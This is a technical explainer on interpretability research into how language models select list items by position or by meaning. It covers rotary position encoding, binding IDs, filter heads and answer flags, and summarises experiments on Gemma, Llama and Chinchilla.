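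The markers help with both ends of the list. The first word always follows "Q:" and the last word always comes before the line break, however long the words are. The middle word has a comma on either side, which is also true of all three inner words in a list of five. That leaves ordinal position, and even this isn't enough by itself, because the middle word is second in a list of three and third in a list of five. To find it, a model also has to use the length of the list. (A head that searches for a fruit needs none of these cues.)

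Causal masking prevents later tokens from affecting a word's vector. The vector at "bread" can record that the word is first, and the vector at "stone" can record that the word is second, but not that it is in the middle. Similarly, the vector at "wheel" can't record that the word is last. A head could still find the last word by attending three tokens back. It could also attend to the line break, whose vector can contain information about the word before it. Neither method requires counting, which may make "last" easier than "middle".

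This advantage may not extend far from the end. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that models struggle to locate the last few items of a list, even when they give its length correctly. The paper speculates that a model stores a running count at each item. The model could then get the length from the count at the final item, but it would have to subtract one count from another to work out how far an earlier item is from the end.

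### Attending by distance and by meaning

How could a head attend exactly three tokens back? Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, studied this in Gemma 7B, an open Google model. Rotary encoding divides each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair at its own speed. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. If a key is $r$ tokens behind the query, pair $m$ adds this to the match score, apart from the usual scaling:

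$$|q^{(m)}|\,|k^{(m)}|\cos(\phi_m + g_m r)$$

Here $g_m$ is the pair's speed and $\phi_m$ is the angle between its query and key parts before rotation. Suppose the fastest pair lines up perfectly at a distance of three tokens. Its contribution falls to 54% of the maximum at four tokens and to −42% at five, so this pair can easily separate "wheel" from "stone". The slowest pair contributes almost the same amount at all these distances, so it can't tell the two words apart by distance, but it can match a word's meaning wherever the word is.

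Barbero and colleagues prove that a head can give its highest score to any chosen distance. This works even if all the keys are the same vector $k$ before rotation. If the query is $k$ rotated so as to cancel the turn at distance $r_0$, the score at distance $r$ is

$$s(r) = \sum_m |k^{(m)}|^2 \cos\big(g_m (r - r_0)\big)$$

At $r = r_0$ every cosine equals 1, and no other distance scores as high.

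Gemma 7B contains heads that attend by distance. Some attend to the current token and others to the previous one, whatever those tokens are, and these heads mostly use the fastest pairs. Across the whole model, the queries and keys are longest in the slow pairs, which Barbero and colleagues think carry meaning. One head uses both distance and content, attending to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start of the text. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

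The length of a pair only limits how much it can affect the score, so these measurements don't show what the pair does. Barbero and colleagues also tested this more directly by training 2-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs. The models without that rotation predicted text slightly better on one dataset (a perplexity of 4.441 instead of 4.463, where lower is better) and about equally well on another. Rotating the slow pairs seems to do little good, as we would expect if those pairs serve to match meaning.

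Rotary encoding has a drawback for tasks like "take the third word, whatever it is". The angle in the cosine depends on both content and distance, so a change in one can look like a change in the other. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) introduces an encoding that separates them. It did far better than rotary encoding on a test that requires a model to select by position alone or by content alone.

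### The order of options in a multiple-choice question

Distance alone wouldn't help a model choose among four options of varying length. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, turns its choice of an option into a letter. Each prompt contains a question and four options labelled A to D, and the model has to answer with a letter. Chinchilla chose the correct letter 68% of the time on a standard benchmark. Versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing.

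Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward layer directly raised the score of the correct letter. They found that 45 of these components, 32 of them heads, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they patched all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question. The 45 include heads they call "correct letter heads", which attend from the final token to the label of the correct option and copy the letter.

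Because of causal masking, the vector at "B" can't draw on the option's text, which comes after the label, so it can't record that option B is correct. Path patching showed that much of this information reaches the correct letter heads through their queries. Other heads attend from the final token to the end of the correct option's text, and their outputs change those queries. The position signal in GPT-2 small also acts through the queries of later heads.

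To find out what the queries and keys encode, the researchers collected them from 1,024 questions, taking the queries at the final token and the keys at the four labels. They split each vector into its average over the dataset and the deviation from that average:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \delta_q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta_k + \delta_q \cdot \delta_k$$

Only the last term contained much information about which label was correct. Three dimensions captured 65–80% of the variance in the deviations, and the heads worked just as well when the researchers kept only these three. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys formed four clusters, one for each label, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for a given answer pointed towards the matching cluster.

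This could be a code for position ("first", "second", "third" and "fourth") or for the letters themselves. Four cluster centres that average to zero span at most three dimensions whatever they represent, so the two codes could look the same. Ordinary questions can't be used to tell them apart, because A is always the first option.

Lieberum and colleagues therefore changed the labels. With random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version of the heads still recovered between a third and a half of the loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct letter a lower probability. The queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but their components in those directions were smaller. So the heads represent the second label partly as they represent B, even when it is a different letter, which suggests a partial code for ordinal position. The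 rest of the code may be specific to the letters A to D. Or the model may have a general code for order that works poorly on randomly labelled lists because they are rare in its training data.

With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly at the task, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The researchers noticed that these heads paid almost no attention to the numbers. This result provides little evidence about ordinal position, because researchers can't tell how a head distinguishes between labels if it doesn't attend to any of them. Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference.

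The patching experiments also suggest that token position isn't the main cue. The two questions usually had different lengths, so their labels were at different token positions, yet the heads still found the right one. But even the random-letter test used printed labels. A list like "bread, stone, wheel" has none, so any information about order in such a list must be stored at the words themselves or the punctuation between them.

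### Order as a link between words

Some of the best evidence that models store order at words comes from research on binding, which is how a model keeps track of which words in a text belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used passages that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand. They proposed that it marks each word with the pair it belongs to, by adding one vector to the person and another to the country. It can then look for the country whose mark belongs to the same pair as the person's. For the $k$-th pair, the vectors at the person $e$ and the country $a$ would be

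$$f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$, which together represent the pair's binding ID, don't depend on the particular words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over many passages, then used it to exchange the IDs of the two countries. In the original LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Exchanging the IDs of both the people and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

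The researchers then moved the words' rotary positions past each other without changing the binding IDs. The model's answers hardly changed, although countries became somewhat more likely when they were moved closer to the question. If the model had relied on token position, it would have swapped the people's cities.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small set of directions in the model's activations that mainly encode the order in which entities and attributes appear. Changing the activations along these directions changes which attribute the model connects to which entity. A binding ID doesn't have to represent order, since any two distinct marks would keep the pairs apart. The paper defines order for items whether or not a relation links them, so a model might encode it for plain lists too.

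### Three ways to retrieve a word

In longer lists, order becomes less reliable. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of related words, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question like "What does Tim love?". They distinguished three mechanisms that could find "tea":

- The positional mechanism uses the fact that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the drink or food from that group.
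- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the word "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already retrieved.

Causal masking makes the last of these necessary for some questions. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the lexical mechanism can't work, because "Tim" comes before "tea" and so the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim". The model can retrieve this pointer through the word "tea" in the question and then follow it.

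To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts for which each mechanism would give a different answer. In the example, the second prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They saved the residual stream at the second prompt's final token, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the run on the first prompt.

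| What the patched stream conveys | Answer on the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Position: the second group | jam |
| Lexical: the group with "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The model might answer "pie" because the stream already contains that word, with no pointer involved. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer in the second prompt to "cod", which doesn't appear in the first. If the stream contained the answer, the model would now produce "cod". It didn't when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched the next one. So the earlier layer seems to carry a pointer, which the model can't follow when the word is missing from the first prompt, and the word itself arrives one layer later.

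The main experiment used nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two of the models did all ten.

### Position at the start, middle and end

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost completely determines the answer when the patched position is at the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounts for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers come from groups near the patched position, as if the signal for "tenth" also partly indicated "ninth" and "eleventh". The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise and have more influence on the answer in the middle of the list.

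The experiment deliberately makes the three mechanisms point to different words, whereas in an ordinary prompt they all point to the same one, so the 20% doesn't measure the model's accuracy on middle items. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism point to the same word as one of the other two, the model consistently chose that word.

To describe how the signals combine, the researchers fitted a formula for the score $Y_i$ of the candidate answer in group $i$:

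$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i = i_R\}$$

The three mechanisms point to the groups with indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. Position contributes a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, and the other two mechanisms each raise the score of a single group. The next table shows how closely versions of this formula matched the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on one task, where 1 means identical probabilities. The columns give the answer's place within its group of three words.

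| Version | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Position alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that exact position alone does worse than equal probabilities, partly because it puts all the probability on one group and so does very badly whenever the model picks a neighbour. A blurred position signal does much better, even without the other mechanisms. The older view's bigger mistake may therefore have been to assume that the signal picks out exactly one item.

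In the fitted formula, the bell curve is narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrow again towards the end. The narrowing at the end is surprising because, with causal masking, the vectors at the 20th group are the same whether the list stops there or continues to 30, so being last can't make them more distinct. Some of the advantage at the end could come from having fewer neighbours. If the model's choices followed a bell curve centred on the target with a standard deviation of one place, it would choose the target about 40% of the time in the middle of the list and about 57% at either end, where the choices could spread in only one direction. The rest of the advantage could come from the final token, which can draw on the whole list and is closest to its end.

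Adding groups also makes the text longer, so the blur might depend on distance in tokens instead of the number of items. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as the list of 20. The results changed little, which suggests that the number of items is the main factor. Length did matter with about 10,000 tokens of filler. The position signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and remained stronger in the second half.

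*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates a component for order from a lexical one in the queries and keys of attention heads. A head would need the order component there to attend by ordinal position. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) finds that the model's internal state at the question contains the position of the relevant fact in the order of mention. This information transfers to new texts, and positions in the middle of a list are closer together. Position is counted in facts rather than in the entities they mention, so what a model counts in a plain list of words could depend on how it divides the list.

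### Retrieving an item by position alone

In the binding experiments, the position comes from the question. In Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 98% to 8% when Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the final token from attending to the word being asked about and the token after it. The query "bread, stone, wheel" contains no such word, so the model has no name to look up or pointer to follow. If the task is to give the middle item, the position has to come from the examples or from an added vector.

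Gur-Arieh and colleagues created a similar situation by changing the second prompt so that the lexical or reflexive mechanism pointed to a word that wasn't in the first prompt. The model then used position instead, and its answers spread over the groups around the right one. A function vector for "middle word" might have the same problem in a long list. There was a similar problem with Merullo and colleagues' fixed vectors for the middle objects of longer lists.

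Todd and colleagues' lists have only three or five words, which should make the problem much milder. Earlier binding studies could explain models' answers by position alone with two or three groups, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the signal for middle groups weakened gradually as they increased the number of groups from three to 20. Short lists therefore favour selection by ordinal position. Distance and markers also produce the same answer most easily in short lists, so a test of function vectors would need to vary word length as well as the number of items.

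## Heads that search a list by meaning

A model can find the fruit in a list by searching for an item with the right meaning, whatever its position. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) traces this search to a small group of attention heads, called filter heads, in the middle layers of two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B. A filter head's query encodes a condition, such as "is a fruit", and the head attends to the items that meet it. When the researchers moved these queries from one prompt to another, the model usually applied the first prompt's condition to the second prompt's list.

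This is direct evidence that queries can control which item a model selects. But the conditions are about meaning, and there is much less evidence about position.

The prompts contain no solved examples. Each one contains a list, then a question about it in words, then "Answer:". Filter heads matter much less when the question comes before the list.

### Swapping the query

The experiment uses two prompts that have different conditions and no list items in common. Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with these lists:

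| | Source prompt | Destination prompt |
|---|---|---|
| List | cherry, knife, pants, ambulance | binder, peach, watch, scooter, phone |
| Task | Find the fruit | Find the vehicle |
| Usual answer | cherry | scooter |
| Answer if the swap works | | peach |

The swap has three steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the head's query at the final token, which is the colon after "Answer".
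2. Run the model on the destination prompt as usual. The head attends mainly to "scooter".
3. Run the destination prompt again, but replace the head's query at the colon with the saved one. The keys and values still come from the destination list.

In the third run, head 19 in layer 35 of Llama 3.3 shifts its attention from the vehicle to the fruit. This intervention is more specific than patching the head's output, which would also transfer whatever the head had copied from the source list.

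The saved query might still encode "cherry" instead of "is a fruit", in which case the head would attend to "peach" because a peach resembles a cherry more than a scooter does. To rule this out, Sharma and colleagues took queries from source prompts that asked for a fruit but had no fruit in the list. Swapping these queries into Llama 3.3 still worked in 410 of 512 cases, or 80%.

### Locating the heads

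Swapping the query of a single head rarely changes the model's answer. Head 19 in layer 35 has the largest effect, raising the logit of the target item by about 3.5, but many other filter heads have almost no effect by themselves. When only one head attends to the target item, the others still attend to the original item, and backup heads can compensate for the change.

Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for a set of heads that could change the answer together. They gave the $j$-th head in each layer $\ell$ a switch $m_{\ell j}$ and set its query at the final token to

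$$q_{\ell j} \leftarrow m_{\ell j}\, q^{\text{src}}_{\ell j} + (1 - m_{\ell j})\, q^{\text{dest}}_{\ell j}$$

A switch at 1 inserts the source query, and a switch at 0 leaves the destination query in place. The full set of switches is called a mask. The researchers learned all the switches at once from 1,024 examples by minimising

$$\mathcal L = -z(c_{\text{targ}}) + \operatorname*{mean}_{c \neq c_{\text{targ}}} z(c) + \lambda \sum_{\ell, j} |m_{\ell j}|$$

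where $z(c)$ is the logit of list item $c$ and $c_{\text{targ}}$ is the target, "peach" in the example. The first two terms favour heads that raise the target above the other items. The last term is a penalty for every head in the set, and $\lambda$ controls its size. The best value of $\lambda$ left 79 heads, about 1.5% of the 5,120 in Llama 3.3. With a smaller penalty the set included heads that only added noise, and with a larger one it lost heads that the task needed.

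This formula does not reward a head for attending to the right item, but the 79 heads together attend mainly to the items that meet the condition. Sharma and colleagues also tried choosing 79 heads by their attention patterns and 79 by their individual effects, but the learned mask gave the best results.

Selecting heads by their attention patterns can miss important ones in other models too. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tests a published ranking of heads in a model that processes images. The ranking is based on where the heads attend while the model describes comic strips. Its top 100 heads include 23 of the 32 that read the selected part of the image, but only 3 of 18 heads involved in other steps, such as binding.

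### The causality score

To test a set of heads, Sharma and colleagues swapped the queries of all the heads in the set at once and checked which item in the destination list had the highest probability. The causality score is the proportion of cases in which that item was the target. The source answer, the usual destination answer and the target were always three different words, so a model that kept its usual answer or copied the source answer would score zero. Tokens outside the list didn't count, so the score measures which listed item the model gives the highest probability, not whether it would produce that item.

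Each score comes from 512 examples that the model answers correctly without intervention. In the main tests, the researchers swapped the queries at the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon, because the model could begin its search at "Answer". Swapping only at the colon lowered the score for object categories from 0.863 to 0.819.

The researchers located the heads on questions about object categories and then tested the same heads on other conditions.

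| Condition | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | Gemma 2 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| A person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| A landmark's country | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| A person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 |

Smaller models in the same families also have filter heads. On object categories, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.826 and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 0.856.

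The scores for nationality and landmarks may be low because the model hasn't yet retrieved the relevant fact at the item. When Sharma and colleagues added an instruction before the list to recall people's nationalities, the nationality score in Llama 3.3 rose to 0.625. A similar instruction raised the landmark score to 0.670.

Llama 3.3 can answer the rhyme questions in the test, but swapping these heads' queries hardly ever makes it apply a different rhyme condition. It may use other heads for rhymes, since the researchers chose these using object categories. The heads also didn't show their usual attention pattern in further examples about alphabetical order and the number of letters in a word. An item's place in a list, like its rhyme, isn't part of the word's meaning, so these heads may not be able to find "the third item" even though they can find fruits and actors.

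Filter heads still work well when the list changes. The score in Llama 3.3 stayed close to 0.8 with seven items besides the target. In Gemma 2, the score was between 0.76 and 0.85 when queries were moved between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and putting the items on one line or in a bulleted list made little difference.

### What the keys contribute

If the query holds the condition, each item's key should hold the information that the head checks against that condition. To test this, Sharma and colleagues swapped the query as before and also exchanged the keys of two items in the destination list, the target and an item that met neither condition. In the example, they could exchange the keys of "watch" and "peach" while leaving each word's value in place.

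The model now favored the unrelated item, such as "watch", in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%). The heads apparently attended to whichever item had a fruit's key and copied its value. The test covered only single-token items.

Conditions can also be added together. Sharma and colleagues added the query for "find the fruit" to the query for "find the vehicle" and inserted the sum into a prompt with a third condition. Apart from the usual scaling and the position encoding, the match score of item $i$ is then

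$$(q_{\text{fruit}} + q_{\text{vehicle}}) \cdot k_i = q_{\text{fruit}} \cdot k_i + q_{\text{vehicle}} \cdot k_i$$

An item can score high by matching either condition, so the sum works like "fruit or vehicle". Each test list contained exactly one item that met either condition, and the model preferred that item in 334 of 512 cases (0.65). This is lower than the score for a single condition, but both conditions remain usable in the sum.

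A query could in principle combine meaning with order in the same way. Suppose that being a fruit adds 5 to an item's match score and each step down the list subtracts 1. For "horse, plum, rabbit, fig", the scores are 0, 4, −2 and 2. If the head attends only to these words, "plum", the first fruit, gets about 87% of its attention and "fig" about 12%. This works because order affects the scores less than being a fruit does, so it mainly decides between the two fruits.

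### The first match and the last match

Two of the tasks require the model to combine meaning with order. One asks for the first item of a category, such as the first building in "church, scarf, pendant, slow cooker, temple", which is "church". The other asks for the last item of a category, such as the last animal in "horse, anklet, golf ball, cow, necklace", which is "cow". Taking the last word of that list, which doesn't depend on what the words mean, would give "necklace" instead.

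Llama 3.3 answered 99.3% of questions correctly when only one item matched, but 78.4% when it had to give the first match and 87.0% when it had to give the last. All four models did better on the last match than on the first. Items near the final token may be easier to pick out, which would explain the difference, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test this.

They located the filter heads for each task separately. They then disabled these heads by restricting their attention from the final token to the start of the prompt, so that the heads could not bring in information from the list or the question. The table gives Llama 3.3's accuracy on examples it answers correctly when no heads are disabled.

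| Task | Heads disabled | Filter heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the one match | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the letter of the one match | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Give the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Give the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model needs these heads to select an item. Without them, it can still mostly count matches or check whether there is one, so it must have other ways to do those tasks.

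A loss of order information can't fully explain the low accuracy on the last match. If the model could still recognise the animals but not their order, it would presumably choose one of the two in a list like the one above and be right about half the time. Its accuracy was 9.2%, so it seems to have lost the ability to find or copy matching items. The result therefore doesn't show whether the heads also determine which match comes last.

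Most of the heads are useful for more than one of the selection tasks. Heads located on one selection task scored at least 0.70 on the others, except for those located on the task of giving a letter. But a query from a "first match" or "last match" prompt works well in another prompt of the same task and poorly in a different task. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the condition may be entangled with information about the task.

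A simple preference for early items wouldn't explain this. In the made-up example above, the query for "first fruit" would also find the only fruit in a list, because the fruit part outweighs the order part. The real queries may combine meaning and order in a more complicated way. Or the model may work in stages, with some heads finding all the fruits and later heads choosing among them. A query taken from one stage would then be of little use in a task without the same stages.

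The good results within each task don't show that the queries contain "first" or "last" either. If the source prompt is "find the first fruit" and the destination prompt is "find the first vehicle", both specify the first match, so the model could get "first" from parts of the destination run that the researchers did not change. A better test would move a query from a "find the first fruit" prompt into a "find the last fruit" prompt with the same list. If the model switched from the last fruit to the first, the query would have to carry information about order.

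### Distance in tokens

Sharma and colleagues saved the queries before rotary encoding and inserted them at the same stage of the destination run. They take the method's success as a sign that filter heads are mostly insensitive to position, but the method by itself removes only some of the information about position. The model rotates the inserted query to suit its new place, so its position in the source prompt no longer matters. A preference for a certain distance, as in Barbero and colleagues' construction, would survive. For example, a query that favours tokens seven places back would still do so in the destination prompt.

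The results are better evidence that the heads search by meaning, because with the swapped queries they find the fruit in lists of different lengths and in different languages, where its distance from the final token varies. A head that relied mainly on distance would often pick the wrong item.

Sharma and colleagues ran another experiment that seems to remove the rotation altogether. They split the matrix $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, which determines how well a query and key match without rotary encoding, into simple components. They learned which components to swap, then recomputed the match scores with a formula without rotation. With components from filter heads alone, the causality score was 0.766 for object categories and 0.752 for professions. These heads can apparently find an item by meaning without information about its distance.

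### Order information in the queries

A query that ignores distance can still contain information about ordinal position. When a swap failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same place as the source answer. In the example, "cherry" is first in its list, so this error would be choosing "binder", the first item in the other list.

To remove this effect, Sharma and colleagues made several versions of each source prompt with the correct answer in different places, and averaged the queries. If $f$ is the part of the query that encodes "is a fruit" and $p_i$ is an additional part that depends on the answer being in place $i$, the average over $n$ places is

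$$\bar q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (f + p_i) = f + \bar p$$

Averaging the queries keeps the condition at full strength but blends the order information, so the result should no longer single out one position. Averaging raised causality scores by 7 to 10 points, and all the main results above use it.

Sharma and colleagues think this order information may come from filter heads in earlier layers. Once these heads have found the cherry, their outputs could include its place in the list. Later filter heads would then compute their queries from a residual stream that contains this information.

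Sharma and colleagues tested the outputs with pairs of prompts that had the same items in a different order. When they patched the outputs of the 79 heads from the first prompt into the second, the first prompt's answer became more probable than usual, and so did the item that had taken its position in the second prompt. The outputs seem to convey both the selected item and its position. Sharma and colleagues call the findings somewhat inconclusive, because the outputs of earlier heads might also pass the condition on to later heads, which would then find the first prompt's answer again.

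Patching the entire residual stream at the last two tokens between prompts with different lists had a similar effect. In layers 30 to 55, the item that met the source condition became the model's top choice, with a causality of about 70% in the most important layers. The item in the same position as the source answer also gained, though less. Part of that gain may be unrelated to position, since a randomly chosen item also gained slightly.

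Order information in a query can therefore plausibly pull a filter head towards an item because of its place in the list. The evidence is indirect, though. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many errors were of this kind, and averaging could also remove other details that vary with the arrangement of the list. Researchers could separate these effects by averaging queries from many different lists in which the answer is always third. If order was the problem, that average should still pull attention towards the third item.

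In these prompts, the model searches for a fruit and gets information about its place in the list only after finding it. In a task like "take the last word", the model would have to use the order from the start to find the answer. Averaging across prompts wouldn't remove the order information in that task, because the answer is last in every prompt.

### The comparison with function-vector heads

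Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on other kinds of heads, using 79 of each. The second column of figures shows the average change in the target's logit, and the third shows accuracy after they disabled the heads.

| Heads | Causality | Change in logit | Accuracy when disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter heads | 0.863 | +9.03 | 22.5% |
| Function-vector heads | 0.002 | −2.13 | 88.3% |
| Concept-copying heads | 0.080 | +5.23 | 98.2% |
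| Random heads | 0.00 | −0.96 | 99.6% |

Ordinary induction heads also had a causality of 0.00. Only 7 of the 79 function-vector heads are also filter heads, although both kinds are concentrated in the middle layers.

The causality score of 0.002 shows that the queries of function-vector heads don't carry a portable condition the way those of filter heads do. The score measures only the effect of swapping queries, whereas Todd and colleagues, and later Yin and Steinhardt, identified function-vector heads by the effect of their outputs. Function vectors could therefore still contribute to this kind of selection through what those outputs do to later heads.

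Suppose function-vector heads read the condition from the question and pass it to later filter heads. The source prompt asks for a fruit, and the destination prompt asks for a vehicle. If researchers insert the function-vector heads' queries from the source prompt into the destination prompt, these heads may still attend to the same part of the question, which now contains "vehicle". They would then pass "vehicle" to the filter heads, and the answer wouldn't change. The function-vector heads would score close to zero even though the filter heads depended on them.

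The filter heads' high score is also compatible with this, because swapping a filter head's query replaces the finished condition, whichever components supplied it. To find out whether function-vector heads helped supply the condition, researchers would have to patch those heads' outputs and measure how the filter heads' queries and attention change.

Accuracy fell by about 12 points when Sharma and colleagues disabled the function-vector heads, which suggests that these heads play some role. The researchers think the heads may contribute information such as the expected format of the answer. Some of the drop could also come from disabling the seven heads that belong to both groups.

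The researchers may also have underestimated the importance of function-vector heads because of the prompts they used. They located these heads with Todd and colleagues' data, which demonstrates each task with examples, but tested them on prompts that state the task in words. Davidson and colleagues found that models use mostly different heads to represent a task when it is demonstrated than when it is stated. If the prompt contained solved examples instead of a question, filter heads might depend more on the function-vector heads to supply the condition.

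## When the task is known before the list is read

Solved examples come before the list that the model has to process, whereas the main tests of filter heads put the question after the list. When the question comes last, causal masking prevents the model from checking items against it while reading the list. When the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store an answer flag in the item's representation to mark that it fits. At the final token, the model then only has to find the flag.

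Sharma and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B use such flags when the question comes first. They compare the two strategies to lazy evaluation in programming, which computes a value when it is needed, and eager evaluation, which computes it in advance.

### Filter heads when the question comes first

Putting the question before or after the list makes almost no difference to accuracy. Llama 3.3 finds the one item of a given category 99.32% of the time in either order, and accuracy in the three smaller models changes by about one percentage point at most. But when both prompts put the question first, swapping the queries of the filter heads hardly ever makes the model apply the other prompt's condition. The table gives the causality scores for Gemma 2 27B.

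| Source of the query | Inserted into a question-last prompt | Inserted into a question-first prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question-last prompt | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question-first prompt | 0.190 | 0.055 |

There seem to be two reasons for the low score of 0.055. Inserting a question-last query into a question-first prompt halves the score, as we would expect if flags in the list competed with the inserted condition. Moving a query the other way reduces the score to less than a quarter, although the list then has no flags. So the queries in question-first prompts probably carry the condition less strongly. If the two losses were independent, together they would bring the score down to about

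$$0.824 \times \frac{0.412}{0.824} \times \frac{0.190}{0.824} \approx 0.095$$

The actual score is lower still.

In Llama 3.3, queries from question-first prompts score 0.398 when inserted into question-last prompts, compared with 0.863 when both prompts put the question last. The filter heads therefore still partly encode the condition when the question comes first. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms work in parallel, with flags usually dominating in question-first prompts.

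### Erasing the flags

If the model relies on flags, erasing them should make it fail. To erase them, Sharma and colleagues replaced the vectors of each list item, such as "peach", in every layer with the vectors for the same word in a neutral text without a question. Accuracy fell to 46.09% in question-first prompts but stayed at 96.06% in question-last prompts.

The question-last result is an important control because it shows that the replacement vectors still contain the information about a peach that the model needs. The drop in question-first prompts must therefore come from losing something the model adds when it has already processed the question.

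An accuracy of 46% is still well above the 20% expected from picking one of five items at random. The filter heads may find some answers without flags. Some flags may also have remained, because the researchers replaced only the vectors at the items themselves. The comma after "peach", like the item itself, comes after the question, so its vector could record that the previous item fits.

### Planting a flag on another item

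The strongest evidence comes from moving a flag to an item that neither of two prompts asks for. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with the list "watch, peach, truck, monkey, knife". Suppose that the source prompt asks for the fruit and the destination prompt asks for the vehicle. The test then works as follows:

1. Run the source prompt and save the residual stream at the last two tokens, after one chosen layer.
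2. Run the destination prompt and insert the saved stream at the same two tokens and the same layer.
3. In the same run, replace the vectors at "monkey" in every layer with those from a prompt that asks for an animal. Replace the vectors at every other item with those from a prompt whose question the item doesn't fit, such as one that asks for furniture.

Now only "monkey" should carry a flag. The model will answer "peach" if it follows the condition in the inserted stream, and "truck" if it follows the question still in the destination prompt. It should answer "monkey" only if it looks for a flag.

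In question-first prompts, the model consistently picked "monkey" when the researchers inserted the stream in early to middle layers. Without step 3, it favored "truck" after early-layer insertions, as expected from the original flags. After late-layer insertions, it answered "peach" because the final tokens already contained the source prompt's decision. In question-last prompts, step 3 made almost no difference. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2.

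The new vectors must contain something like "this item fits the question", which the model uses even though the question has changed. Making "monkey" more animal-like would not explain the result, because the altered run contains no other request for an animal. The model also has the information that a monkey is an animal in question-last prompts, where the replacement has almost no effect.

The experiment doesn't show how the model represents the flag, because the researchers replaced each item's vectors completely. The model might use one common mark for every kind of question, or different marks for fruits and animals that all draw attention from the final token. To find out, researchers could average the difference between flagged and unflagged versions of many items, and add only that difference to a new item's vectors. Feng and Steinhardt used a similar method to isolate binding IDs.

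### Why a model might store flags

A language model learns to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why it would mark an item for use several tokens later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for this kind of preparation. With pre-caching, training leads the model to compute something at one token that is useful only for later ones. With breadcrumbs, what the model computes to predict the next token also happens to help later.

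To compare pre-caching with breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained models so that errors on later tokens could not change what the model computes at earlier ones. They found clear evidence of pre-caching on artificial data designed to require it. Results on ordinary language fitted breadcrumbs better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

Either explanation could apply to flags. Knowing that "peach" is the fruit hardly helps the model predict the comma after it, which suggests pre-caching. But it might help the model predict the next item if lists with one fruit rarely contain a second, in which case the flag could be a breadcrumb.

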